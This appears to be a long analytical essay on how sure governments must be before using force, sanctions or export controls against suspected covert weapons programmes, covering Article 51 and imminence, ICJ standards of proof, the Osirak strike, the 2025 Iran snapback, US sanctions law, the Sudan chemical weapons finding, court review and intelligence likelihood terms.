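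Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The defending state must immediately report its actions to the Security Council, as the United States did in letters about Iran in 2025 and 2026. Its force must be necessary, meaning that no peaceful measure would protect the state, and proportionate. An armed attack does not have to be very large. The association's committee thought the term would cover most uses of force likely to cause casualties or significant damage to property. Building a weapon in secret is not a use of force. It may break a treaty and so justify countermeasures, but those cannot include force. A government that wants to bomb a covert plant without the Council's permission therefore has to argue that it may act in self-defence before an armed attack occurs.

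### The *Caroline* and the meaning of imminence

Lawyers who make that argument usually begin with the *Caroline* dispute. In 1837 British forces boarded the ship, which they believed was supplying Canadian rebels from the United States, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1842 that self-defence could excuse such an act only if the need was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He also placed the burden of proof on Britain, as the state that had used force, to show that its officers had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

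The judges at Nuremberg relied on Webster's formula in assessing Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing. They found that no landing had been imminent and that, at most, Germany might have prevented a later Allied occupation.

Lawyers still disagree about whether this older right survived the Charter. Josef Kunz wrote in 1947 that an imminent attack is not enough under Article 51. Derek Bowett argued in 1958 that the article left the traditional right intact. The French text of the Charter is less restrictive about timing than the English one. By 2018 the International Law Association's committee saw growing support for a right to act against "manifestly imminent attacks", but no clear majority for either side. The International Court of Justice has expressed no view because, it says, no case has raised the question.

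Even the more permissive view gives a government little legal basis for using force against a hidden programme. In 2004 a panel of experts appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted that a state may use force against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it. The panel's example of a threat that is not imminent was another state acquiring the capability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent. Lubell (2014), in *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World*, draws two requirements from the views of states and scholars. The attack must be close in time, and it must be specific and identifiable. Evidence of a secret enrichment plant meets neither requirement without evidence of a plan to use what the plant makes.

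### The last window of opportunity

In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration called for a broader idea of imminence, reasoning that hostile states and terrorists might use weapons of mass destruction without first visibly massing troops. Some lawyers have proposed asking whether the threatened state has reached its last window of opportunity, the last moment at which it could defend itself effectively. With a covert programme, that moment might come years before any attack, for instance just before the suspected state moves its equipment under a mountain.

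This reading has some logic, because a right of self-defence is worth little if it begins only after the chance to use it has gone. Supporters of the reading can also cite the International Court, which said in a 1997 dispute over dams on the Danube that a distant peril might count as imminent once it was certain and inevitable. But that case concerned environmental harm, and Lubell points out that scientific standards can settle forecasts of such harm better than forecasts of what a foreign government will decide to do.

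Lubell mainly objects that the phrase does not identify what the threatened state is trying to stop. It could be trying to stop the other state from acquiring a weapon, preparing an attack, or just moving its facilities out of bombers' reach. In the last case, the test measures the threatened state's opportunity to strike and leaves out whether the other state means to attack. It would also permit the earliest strikes against whichever state was burying its facilities fastest, even if that state was doing so because it feared being bombed. And when the predicted attack is years away, there are more ways for the prediction to prove wrong and more time to try alternatives to force.

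Lubell does allow the gravity of the threat to affect how sure a government must be. In his illustration, a government that would need to be 95 percent certain before acting against an ordinary attack might act at 80 percent if the attack would involve weapons of mass destruction. This resembles the decision theorists' reasoning, but Lubell would apply it only to a specific attack expected in the reasonably foreseeable future, so high stakes could not justify force when the government has no particular attack in mind.

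Few states accepted the broader American doctrine. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, told Parliament in 2004 that international law does not authorise a pre-emptive strike against a threat that is not imminent. In 2016 the United States reaffirmed that an attack must be imminent before a state may use force in self-defence to prevent it.

### What the International Court has accepted as proof

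The International Court of Justice has never ruled on a strike against a suspected weapons programme. But its cases about force and grave accusations show what has happened when governments had to present their evidence to judges.

In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), Britain claimed that Albania had laid the mines that damaged British warships and killed sailors in Albanian waters in 1946, or that another state had laid them with Albania's connivance. The International Court of Justice ruled that a charge of such exceptional gravity required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here". It would not presume Albania responsible merely because the mines were in its waters.

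But the judges recognised that the state that controls the territory controls much of the evidence, a difficulty that anyone investigating a covert programme also faces. They therefore allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the channel closely, and naval experts who inspected the site found that the mines had been laid recently. The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships. *Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment on the judgment, observed that the more liberal rule in practice shifted the burden of proof.

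The same reasoning could show that a government knows about a plant inside one of its guarded military bases, but not what the plant is for. The case also limits how a state may gather evidence. Britain had swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to collect proof, and the Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty.

In the *Nicaragua* case, decided in 1986, Nicaragua accused the United States of mining its harbours and supporting the contras, who were fighting to overthrow its government. The United States said it was defending Nicaragua's neighbours, then withdrew from the proceedings. *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ* (Bills 2025) describes how the judges handled evidence about operations that both sides had kept partly secret. They treated press reports with caution, preferred disinterested witnesses to partisan ones, and gave particular weight to officials'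 statements against their own state's interest. By that approach, an official's admission of a secret weapons programme would be strong evidence, although a government might have reason to make a false admission if it wanted its enemies to think it was armed.

The judges held the United States responsible for the mining but not for everything the contras did, because they saw "no clear evidence" that it had controlled the contras closely enough. They required "convincing evidence" for the facts behind its claim of self-defence, and rejected the claim.

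The *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003) arose from American attacks on Iranian oil installations in 1987 and 1988, late in the Iran–Iraq war. The United States said it was responding to a missile that had hit an American-flagged vessel, the *Sea Isle City*, and to a mine that had damaged the warship *Samuel B. Roberts*. On the missile, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had not met its burden of proving an Iranian attack. The evidence about the mine was stronger because other mines moored nearby carried serial numbers linking them to Iran. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It added that even if Iran had laid the mine, the American response was neither necessary nor proportionate.

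Three judges complained that the Court had not explained what evidence would have been enough. According to Green, Judge Buergenthal asked whether evidence had to be convincing, preponderant, overwhelming or beyond a reasonable doubt to count as sufficient. Judge Higgins wrote that there was general agreement that "the graver the charge the more confidence there must be" in the evidence.

In *Armed Activities*, the Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Uganda of invading its territory in 1998. Uganda said that it was defending itself against rebels and that the Congo supported them. Both sides submitted some poor evidence, including a Congolese sketch map of Ugandan positions and, from Uganda, unsigned witness statements and unauthenticated internal documents. In its 2005 judgment the Court preferred contemporary accounts by people with direct knowledge, and findings that had survived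 the cross-examination of witnesses. It decided that Uganda's evidence of Congolese involvement was not "weighty and convincing" and that Uganda had used force unlawfully. It also held that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" outside the article's limits. That would be an obstacle for any government whose case rested on what a rival might do with a new technology.

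The strictest standard comes from *Bosnian Genocide*, a 2007 judgment on Bosnia's claim that Serbia had committed genocide during the wars that followed Yugoslavia's break-up. The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for that charge, which Green considers close to proof beyond a reasonable doubt. It required proof at a high level of certainty for the lesser charge that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, and found Serbia responsible only on that charge.

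Serbia had refused to hand over uncensored records of its Supreme Defence Council, citing national security. Bosnia asked the Court to reverse the burden of proof and to infer genocidal intent from the pattern of the killings. The Court kept the burden on Bosnia and would accept a pattern of conduct as proof of intent only if the pattern could point to nothing else. Few covert programmes would meet that test, because a government can usually suggest another use for the same equipment.

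### Whether the Court is consistent

Green infers from the wording of the judgments that the Court was moving towards clear and convincing evidence as its standard for self-defence in *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms*, and then undid that progress in *Armed Activities*. There the Court wanted "convincing" proof of Ugandan attacks in the eastern Congo, but for an alleged Ugandan air operation at Kitona it seemed to ask only whether Uganda was more likely than not to be responsible. Green thinks the Court is open to a charge of arbitrariness, but not of bias, because the standard changed for both sides.

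He makes the same criticism of *Corfu Channel*, where he sees the Court shift within a single page from "conclusive evidence" to prima facie responsibility and circumstantial proof. His case is weaker here, because the Court mentioned prima facie responsibility to deny that Albania bore it, and circumstantial evidence is a kind of evidence, not a low standard of proof. The judges let Britain rely on indirect facts but still required those facts to exclude reasonable doubt.

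Later studies find more of a pattern in the Court's flexibility. Farnelli argues that it depends on how grave the allegation is and whether the other side has submitted evidence against it. Bills also finds that gravity matters, but does not think it explains everything, since the Court required stronger proof in the genocide cases than in the cases about the use of force. She concludes that the judges have wide but limited discretion and become more cautious when a finding would damage a state's important interests or reputation.

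The effect of that caution depends on which state has to prove its case. In *Nicaragua* a demanding standard protected the United States from responsibility for most of what the contras did. In *Oil Platforms* the standard counted against the United States, which had used force and had to justify it. A government that bombed a suspected weapons plant and claimed self-defence would also have to prove its case.

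These cases also concerned events that had already happened. A court can decide whether a missile hit a ship, and could decide in much the same way whether a secret plant existed. It has much less evidence to examine if the government claims that the plant would have led to an attack.

### Proposed standards for acting before an attack

The American lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell has argued for clear and convincing evidence. She found that American governments had already claimed "compelling" or "convincing" evidence when they bombed Libya in 1986, Iraq in 1993, and Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. Green also supports the clear and convincing standard for proving an armed attack. He thinks a balance of probabilities is too weak a basis for starting a war, but that a state under attack cannot realistically be expected to remove all reasonable doubt before it responds.

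In *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2009), Matthew Waxman proposed a test of reasonable necessity, which assesses the decision to use force in light of what the government could know at the time. This test can allow for both the probability that the weapons exist and the harm they might do, so it is closer to the decision theorists' formula than O'Connell's fixed standard is.

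The "reasonable and objective basis" formula comes from speeches that senior American, British and Australian government lawyers gave in 2016 and 2017, mainly to justify force against terrorist groups. The lawyers accepted that a state could conclude an attack was imminent without specific evidence of where it would take place or of its precise nature. Just Security notes that British leaders had earlier claimed to have "clear evidence" for particular strikes, although they may have meant that their evidence exceeded the legal minimum. Applying the formula to states with suspected weapons programmes would relax both the standard of proof and Lubell's requirement of a specific attack.

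The obvious objection to all three proposals is that no court will review the evidence in time. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and it is slow. It ruled on the first American attack on Iranian oil platforms sixteen years after the attack.

O'Connell's standard is less vulnerable to this objection than the others. A government that expects to have to produce clear and convincing evidence later knows roughly what to collect now, and its own lawyers can object if it has not done so. But a government can also claim to have met the standard without showing that it has. In 1998 the United States struck a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum that it linked to chemical weapons. It never publicly proved the link, and no court required it to.

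Waxman's test is fairer to a government deceived by a bluffing rival, because it does not judge the decision by facts that emerged afterwards. But later reviewers must reconstruct what the government knew, mostly from records the government keeps and can withhold. They would have more information if officials had to record their evidence and doubts before the strike.

The official formula is the hardest to check. Bethlehem's footnote refers to credible "information" rather than evidence, and Just Security notes that a court might not admit such information or give it any weight. A government could therefore act in good faith under this formula and later have no evidence that a court would accept.

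### The strike on Osirak

Israel made the best-known case for destroying a nuclear programme early. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence because the reactor would enable Iraq to make nuclear weapons. In an early version of the last-window argument, it said it could not wait because bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material over the surrounding population.

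The Council did not accept Israel's claim of self-defence. Britain's representative said that there had been "no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defence", echoing Webster. Israel's representative had quoted the British jurist Humphrey Waldock in support of anticipatory action, and Iraq's representative replied that the quotation left out Waldock's condition that the anticipated attack be imminent. In Resolution 487 the Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter and recognised Iraq's right to redress. It also called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to the IAEA, but imposed no sanctions.

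Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA had been inspecting its declared nuclear sites. Israel replied that Iraq could deceive the inspectors, and Iraq's secret work at Tuwaitha later showed that this worry was reasonable. But the Council did not have to decide whether Iraq wanted a bomb, because even conclusive proof of that would not have shown that an attack was imminent.

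In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had explored the option of nuclear weapons before the 1981 strike but had no organised programme to build them. The reactor was also poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs. After the strike, Saddam Hussein's government began a secret weapons programme with far more money and staff than the earlier work had received. It turned to enriching uranium, which was slower and technically harder but could be done in buildings that inspectors did not visit. Braut-Hegghammer judged that ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a nuclear weapon.

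Defenders of the strike reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and might have had one if the reactor had survived. Braut-Hegghammer's findings allow for some delay, since the strike forced Iraq onto the harder route. If she is right about the earlier programme, however, Iraq had the ambition to build a weapon but had not begun trying when Israel attacked, and the attack helped to start that effort.

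## What the law requires before sanctions and export controls

International law hardly regulates how sure a state must be before it stops trading with another. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but did breach a treaty in which the two countries had promised each other freedom of commerce. A state may stop trading on a bare suspicion unless it has made such a promise, in which case it must justify the breach, for instance as a countermeasure.

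Most of the written thresholds come from Security Council resolutions and the domestic law of the states that impose sanctions. Courts have added a few others.

### Threats to the peace

The Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions once it determines that a "threat to the peace" exists, a phrase the Charter does not define. In the *Tadić* case of 1995, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia called this "more of a political concept", but said the Council must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles.

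The Council has made it easier for itself to find a threat to peace in weapons cases. Its Resolution 1540 of 2004 treats the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in general as a threat to international peace. When the Council first imposed sanctions on Iran, in 2006, it cited "proliferation risks" and Iran's failure to do what the IAEA's board had required, without expressly finding that Iran's programme was such a threat. A state can therefore face binding sanctions for leaving doubts unresolved, even if nobody has proved that it is building a weapon.

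The Security Council's voting rules provide some protection against action on weak evidence, since nine of the fifteen members must vote in favour and no permanent member may vote against. But members also vote with their allies, so the size of a majority is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal and created a procedure, usually called snapback, for restoring the UN sanctions. A participating state starts the procedure by notifying the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the commitments. The Council then has 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief. If it does not, the old sanctions return automatically.

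This reverses the usual effect of the veto, because a permanent member that could normally block sanctions can now block only the relief. The resolution sets no standard of proof for the complaining state's belief, but it does set one for the head of the IAEA, who is to report a problem when he has "reasonable grounds to believe" one exists.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure on 28 August 2025. Britain's representative maintained that a participant could start it just by giving notice of what it believed, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The three foreign ministers nevertheless claimed "clear factual evidence", taken item by item from IAEA reports, in the notice that their UN envoys Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025) sent to the Council in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*.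 The deal allowed Iran 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. By May 2025 Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms, including 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60 percent.

Inspectors had measured these quantities, and Iran had announced years earlier that it would stop keeping some of its commitments. The three governments' case was therefore much easier to make than an allegation of a hidden weapons programme, because they had to show only that Iran had exceeded agreed limits.

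The main objections concerned their right to complain. China's representative argued that the United States had caused the crisis by leaving the deal and had "left Iran with no choice" but to reduce its compliance. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the procedure "a clear abuse of process". The resolution to continue the relief received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later the Council rejected a further extension by the same margin (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*), and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

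One attempt to restore sanctions had already failed over who had the right to complain. In 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to start the snapback. In a letter circulated by the UN Security Council (2020), it argued that the resolution still gave it a fixed right to do so. Most Council members replied that it was no longer a participant, and the sanctions did not return.

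Disagreement over the 2025 snapback has weakened enforcement. Russia and China hold that Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025, while Britain, France and the United States hold that the restored sanctions bind every UN member. Both sides repeated these positions at a 2026 meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the expert panel meant to monitor the sanctions, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The Council had never approved the panel's members. A single state could start the return of the sanctions based on its own belief, but it could not make unpersuaded governments apply them.

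### Thresholds in American law

Congress wrote a more elaborate, two-stage test for chemical and biological weapons in 1991, which now appears in the U.S. Code's *Determinations regarding use of chemical or biological weapons* (2023). The first stage begins when the executive branch receives "persuasive information" indicating "the substantial possibility" that a foreign government has used such weapons or made substantial preparation to use them. The president then has 60 days to determine whether the government did use them.

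A substantial possibility may be well below 50 percent, which is reasonable for a test that only opens an inquiry. For the second stage, Congress specified the kinds of evidence the president must consider but not how strong the evidence must be. The president must consider physical and circumstantial evidence, the accounts of victims, witnesses and independent observers, public and private statements, whether the accused government could have obtained the weapons, and whether it would admit UN investigators. A president could then act on a bare probability or insist on near-certainty.

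Preparations to use the weapons can start the inquiry but cannot justify the penalties. This law therefore doesn't cover a government that has a secret nerve-gas plant but has never used the gas. The president has 60 days to make the finding, but a Justice Department opinion reproduced on the Medical and Public Health Law Site concludes that he may delay it when he needs to protect intelligence sources or methods.

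The U.S. Code's *Sanctions against use of chemical or biological weapons* requires the president to end most aid, arms sales and government credit at once if he finds that a government has used such weapons. After three months, he must add at least three measures from a list of six unless he certifies that the use has stopped, the government has given reliable assurances, and inspections or other reliable checks are possible. He can waive most of the sanctions on national security grounds.

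The law on weapons-related trade with Iran requires less evidence, since the president must report a foreign person on "credible information" alone. The *Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* uses the same phrase, adds two more countries and covers purchases from them as well as sales. Penalties are optional, but the original Act required the president to explain in writing any decision not to impose them. He can exempt a company if he determines that it did not knowingly make the transfer, or that the goods did not materially help a weapons programme. The U.S. Congress urged him to ask the company for its account but did not require him to. In Farnelli's terms, credible information places an evidential burden on the company, but the president can classify the report, so the company may not know what it has to rebut.

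The same phrase, "credible information", has a milder effect in the main U.S. sanctions law on investment in Iran, where Congress required the president to open an investigation when he receives such information. The U.S. Code's *Sanctions for Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) requires a written finding that a person contributed to proliferation "materially and with requisite knowledge" before the government must stop buying from that person.

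Export controls have their own test. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people that cannot receive certain American goods without a licence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), officials may add an entity if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) introduced this test and still cited it in *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025).

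The Supreme Court used the phrase "specific and articulable facts" in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) to describe what a police officer needs before stopping and frisking someone. The standard rules out a hunch but requires much less than proof. The Entity List test is also broad, because an official can rely on what a company might do in future and on any foreign policy interest.

| Text | Operative words | What follows |
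|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, snapback | a participant "believes" there is "significant non-performance" | UN sanctions return after 30 days unless the Council votes to continue the relief |
| U.S. Congress, investment in Iran | "credible information" | the president must investigate |
| U.S. Congress, transfers to Iran | "credible information indicating" a transfer | the president must report the person and may impose penalties |
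| Code of Federal Regulations, Entity List | "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" | exporters need a licence |
| U.S. Code, chemical and biological weapons, first stage | "persuasive information" of a "substantial possibility" | the president must decide within 60 days |
| U.S. Code, chemical and biological weapons, second stage | the president must "determine whether" the government used them | sanctions are mandatory, subject to waiver |
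| U.S. Code, nuclear proliferation | a person "materially and with requisite knowledge contributed" | the US government stops buying from that person |

These phrases cannot be ranked neatly by how much proof they require, because several specify what must be true, such as a knowing contribution, but not how sure the president must be of it. The weakest evidence usually leads to an inquiry or affects a single company. Snapback is the exception, since one government's belief can start the process of imposing sanctions on a whole country.

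### The finding against Sudan

In April 2025 the United States determined under the 1991 law that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. It announced the finding in May, and the first sanctions took effect in June. The law provides for a second round after three months, but further measures did not follow until 20 July 2026, nearly fifteen months after the finding. They restricted Sudan's access to American finance and exports and banned its state-owned airlines from American airspace.

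By then the US government had still not disclosed where or when the attacks took place or which chemical Sudan's forces used, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Slaps New Sanctions On Sudan After Chlorine Gas Deployment Claims* (2026). The 1991 law requires the president to report his finding to Congress but not to publish the evidence. The public's information came from journalists. Four anonymous American officials had told the *New York Times* that the chemical was chlorine and that the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, had approved its use.

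Sudan called the accusation baseless. It told the Security Council that neither its embassy in Washington nor the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, had received any proof. allAfrica's *Sudan Again Rejects U.S. Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026) reports that Sudan's envoy also cited earlier American claims about weapons that turned out to be unfounded. Sudan has a strong example of its own in the Khartoum pharmaceutical factory that the United States bombed in 1998.

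Sudan had also set up a national committee to investigate. The State Department objected that this could not replace an OPCW investigation, and Sudan's foreign ministry rejected the remark, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Rejects U.S. Remarks On Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). But the government also said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026), and that it had never meant the committee as a substitute. Sudan's offer to cooperate is hard to assess until inspectors reach the sites.

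Independent evidence has since made the accusation more credible. France 24 drew on social media footage, open-source data and five experts to report that the army dropped two barrels of chlorine near the al-Jaili oil refinery in September 2024, when the Rapid Support Forces held the area. In *Former investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used*, Harding (2026) quotes former investigators who consider the case circumstantial but "very strong". Harding's newspaper is based in Abu Dhabi, and Sudan accuses the United Arab Emirates of arming the Rapid Support Forces, which the Emirates deny. This is a reason to check the newspaper's reporting carefully, but it does not refute France 24's separate work. The United States repeated its accusation at the UN in October 2026, according to Sky News Arabia's *كيماوي الجيش السوداني" على طاولة الأمم المتحدة* (2026).

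An outsider can now reasonably believe that Sudan's army used chlorine at al-Jaili. But nobody outside the US government can tell whether its finding concerned that attack, or how good its evidence was when it imposed the sanctions.

### Review by European courts

Sudan has no obvious court in which to contest the American finding. People and companies sanctioned by the European Union can sue in its courts, which have demanded more evidence than governments wanted to give.

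The leading case is *Kadi II*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2013. The assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had been frozen since 2001 because the UN had listed him as an associate of al-Qaida. The Court held that a listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis". When a listed person contests the reasons, the authorities must show that at least one reason is well founded, and the person does not have to prove the reasons unfounded. The Court found that each reason for listing Kadi was either too vague or lacked evidence to rebut his detailed answers.

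The Court accepted that some evidence must stay secret. The authorities can then show it to the judges, who decide whether the reasons for secrecy are good and whether the listed person can at least have a summary. If the authorities withhold it from the judges too, the court decides the case without it.

*Fulmen*, decided later in 2013, concerned a covert nuclear site. The EU had frozen the assets of Fulmen, an Iranian company, alleging that it had installed electrical equipment at the Fordow enrichment plant before Iran disclosed the plant's existence. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, produced no evidence, arguing that its information came from confidential sources and that secret activity is hard to prove. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the listing because the Council had not given the judges even a summary of its evidence.

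The accusation may still have been true, in which case the ruling freed a company from sanctions after it had helped build a secret enrichment plant. But the Court had asked for little more than some evidence it could check. An exception for covert programmes would have let governments freeze anyone's assets by making an accusation and calling the proof secret.

### Review by American courts

American judges defer more to the government. They usually ask whether an agency had "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept as adequate, which can be less than "more likely than not". The Defense Department still failed this test in 2021 over its listing of the phone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from buying Xiaomi's shares.

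The department relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G networks and artificial intelligence, which it considered essential to modern warfare, and on an award the company's founder had received from the Chinese state. Judge Rudolph Contreras observed that both technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award, including leaders of a company that made infant formula. In March 2021, Contreras ruled that Xiaomi would probably win and suspended the listing. The government abandoned it in May instead of appealing.

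Two later challenges failed. In July 2025 Judge Paul Friedman upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles, and in September he upheld the listing of DJI, which makes drones. In DJI's case he rejected several of the department's arguments, including its claim that the Chinese Communist Party indirectly owned or controlled the company. But he found enough evidence that DJI contributed to China's defence industry, because it had received state recognition and support and its drones had substantial military uses. DJI's policies against military use did not change his conclusion. Both companies appealed.

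The standard of proof was the same in all three cases, but the criteria for listing a company had changed. The department had listed Xiaomi under an older law that required ownership, control or affiliation. Congress had since passed a broader law that also covers "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defence industry. A maker of useful dual-use technology fits that description much more easily. A legislature can therefore make sanctions easier to impose by changing what the government has to prove, even if the standard of proof stays the same.

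Companies on the Entity List have less recourse, because Congress has exempted export controls from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. They can ask a committee of government departments to remove them. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

### Whether sanctions deserve a lower standard

The usual argument for a lower standard of proof is that sanctions and export controls are reversible and have to be quick. An official can still grant a refused licence later, whereas a machine that has reached a weapons plant is hard to get back. Freezing assets works only if the owner has no warning, so the government has to act before it hears the owner's side. The decision theorists' formula supports a lower standard for measures that do little harm to the innocent.

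The argument is sound for measures that are easy to reverse, but the rules on removal make many of them hard to reverse. Under the 1991 American law, sanctions normally last at least a year. To end them without a waiver, the president must certify, among other things, that the accused government is compensating the victims, which an innocent government could hardly do without appearing to confess. Kadi's assets stayed frozen under UN rules for eleven years. Lifting the restored sanctions on Iran would take a new Council resolution, which Britain or France could veto.

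A government also needs stronger evidence from the start if it expects an embargo to last longer. Suppose an embargo does one unit of harm to ordinary people each year, whether or not the accusation is true, and stopping a real programme prevents ten units. If the embargo lasts one year, *C* is 1, *B* is 9 and the threshold is 10 percent. If it lasts five years, *B* and *C* are both 5 and the threshold is 50 percent.

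Iraq was under broad UN sanctions from 1990 to 2003. The Security Council imposed them because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and then kept them largely to make it disarm, although Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks early in that period. People who had no say in the weapons programmes suffered much of the harm.

The scale of such harm is uncertain. Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, estimated that unilateral sanctions cause about 564,000 deaths a year worldwide, but found no clear effect from UN sanctions. The effects of sanctions are hard to separate from those of the wars and bad governments that prompt them. An accused state may also falsify the figures. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli showed in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (2017) that Saddam Hussein's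 government had manipulated a well-known survey that appeared to show a huge rise in child deaths.

Even with this uncertainty, one low standard for all sanctions is hard to defend. Specific and articulable facts seem enough for refusing a licence to one buyer. A broad embargo can do as much harm as some military strikes, so a government should at least think the accusation more likely true than false before imposing one. It should also have to make its case again at fixed intervals, so that the embargo ends if nobody can still support it. But expiry dates can also push governments to act sooner. The European governments triggered the snapback in August 2025 partly because their right to do so would lapse in October, which left them less time to learn whether Iran would let inspectors back in.

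## Weighing the intelligence

Whatever standard of proof a government adopts, it must also judge how good its evidence is. Intelligence analysts do this by combining reports, photographs and records about a programme they have usually never seen.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Human sources can sometimes explain what a programme is for, because they may have worked in it or heard its managers talk. They may also lie, repeat rumours or know only a small part of the work. Good sources are scarce. The WMD Commission found that after 1998 the CIA had no dedicated source of its own that reported on Iraq's weapons programmes. The agency depended on defectors and on foreign intelligence services, which sometimes would not identify their sources.

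Intercepted communications can record officials speaking freely, but a careful government keeps its most sensitive business off channels that others might monitor. In Iraq, intercepts mainly revealed attempts to buy equipment and chemicals. Procurement records can show what a state wants, who supplies it and how hard the state tries to hide the deal. They seldom show what the state does with dual-use goods, and a state that tries to buy a machine may never receive it.

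Satellite photographs show buildings, vehicles and construction, so they are more useful for finding a reactor than a germ laboratory, which can look like any other small building from above. In 2002 American analysts saw trucks moving around Iraqi ammunition depots, judged that they were carrying chemical munitions, and concluded that Iraq had enlarged its stockpile within the past year. After the war, the agency that interprets satellite images decided that the traffic was probably routine maintenance and supply. The analysts had also not realised how much more often satellites were photographing the depots, and some of the apparent increase in activity may have been due to the additional photographs.

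Samples of soil, water or dust can identify a substance far more reliably than an informant can. But a laboratory can confirm only what is in the container it receives, so someone else has to show where the sample came from and that nobody contaminated or switched it. Other instruments detect physical traces such as heat, gases or radiation from a distance. Between June 2000 and January 2003, this kind of collection produced more than 1,000 reports on Iraqi weapons, none of them definitive.

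### Probability and confidence

Analysts have to express both how likely a claim is to be true and how good their basis is for that judgement. The American rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive gives analysts two equivalent sets of terms for likelihood.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
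|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5 percent |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20 percent |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45 percent |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55 percent |
| likely | probable | 55–80 percent |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95 percent |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99 percent |

When analysts call a programme "likely", they mean that the probability it exists is between 55 and 80 percent. That makes it more likely than not, but a decision-maker cannot tell from the word alone whether the evidence reaches the roughly 75 percent that writers often associate with clear and convincing evidence. A programme that analysts call "unlikely" may still have a 40 percent chance of being real.

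A confidence level describes the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 percent. An analyst who has heard from one untested defector might also put the chance of a weapons programme at 50 percent, but with low confidence, because the next piece of evidence could change the figure greatly. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers easily mistake "high confidence" for "very likely".

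The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, found that agencies use the terms inconsistently as a result. A decision-maker who hears "moderate confidence" should therefore ask what evidence is missing and how far it could move the estimate. Low confidence is a reason to look for more evidence if there is time, even when the current probability is high enough to justify action.

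### How much one report should change the estimate

Suppose that 10 percent of the states under suspicion have a covert programme (the base rate). Suppose also that an intelligence source reports a programme in 90 percent of the cases where one exists and in 10 percent of the cases where none does.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 suspected states, 100 have programmes and 900 do not. An intelligence source correctly reports 90 of the 100, but also falsely accuses 90 of the 900. A state that the source accuses therefore has a 50 percent chance of having a programme. People often expect 90 percent because they overlook how many of the suspected states are innocent.

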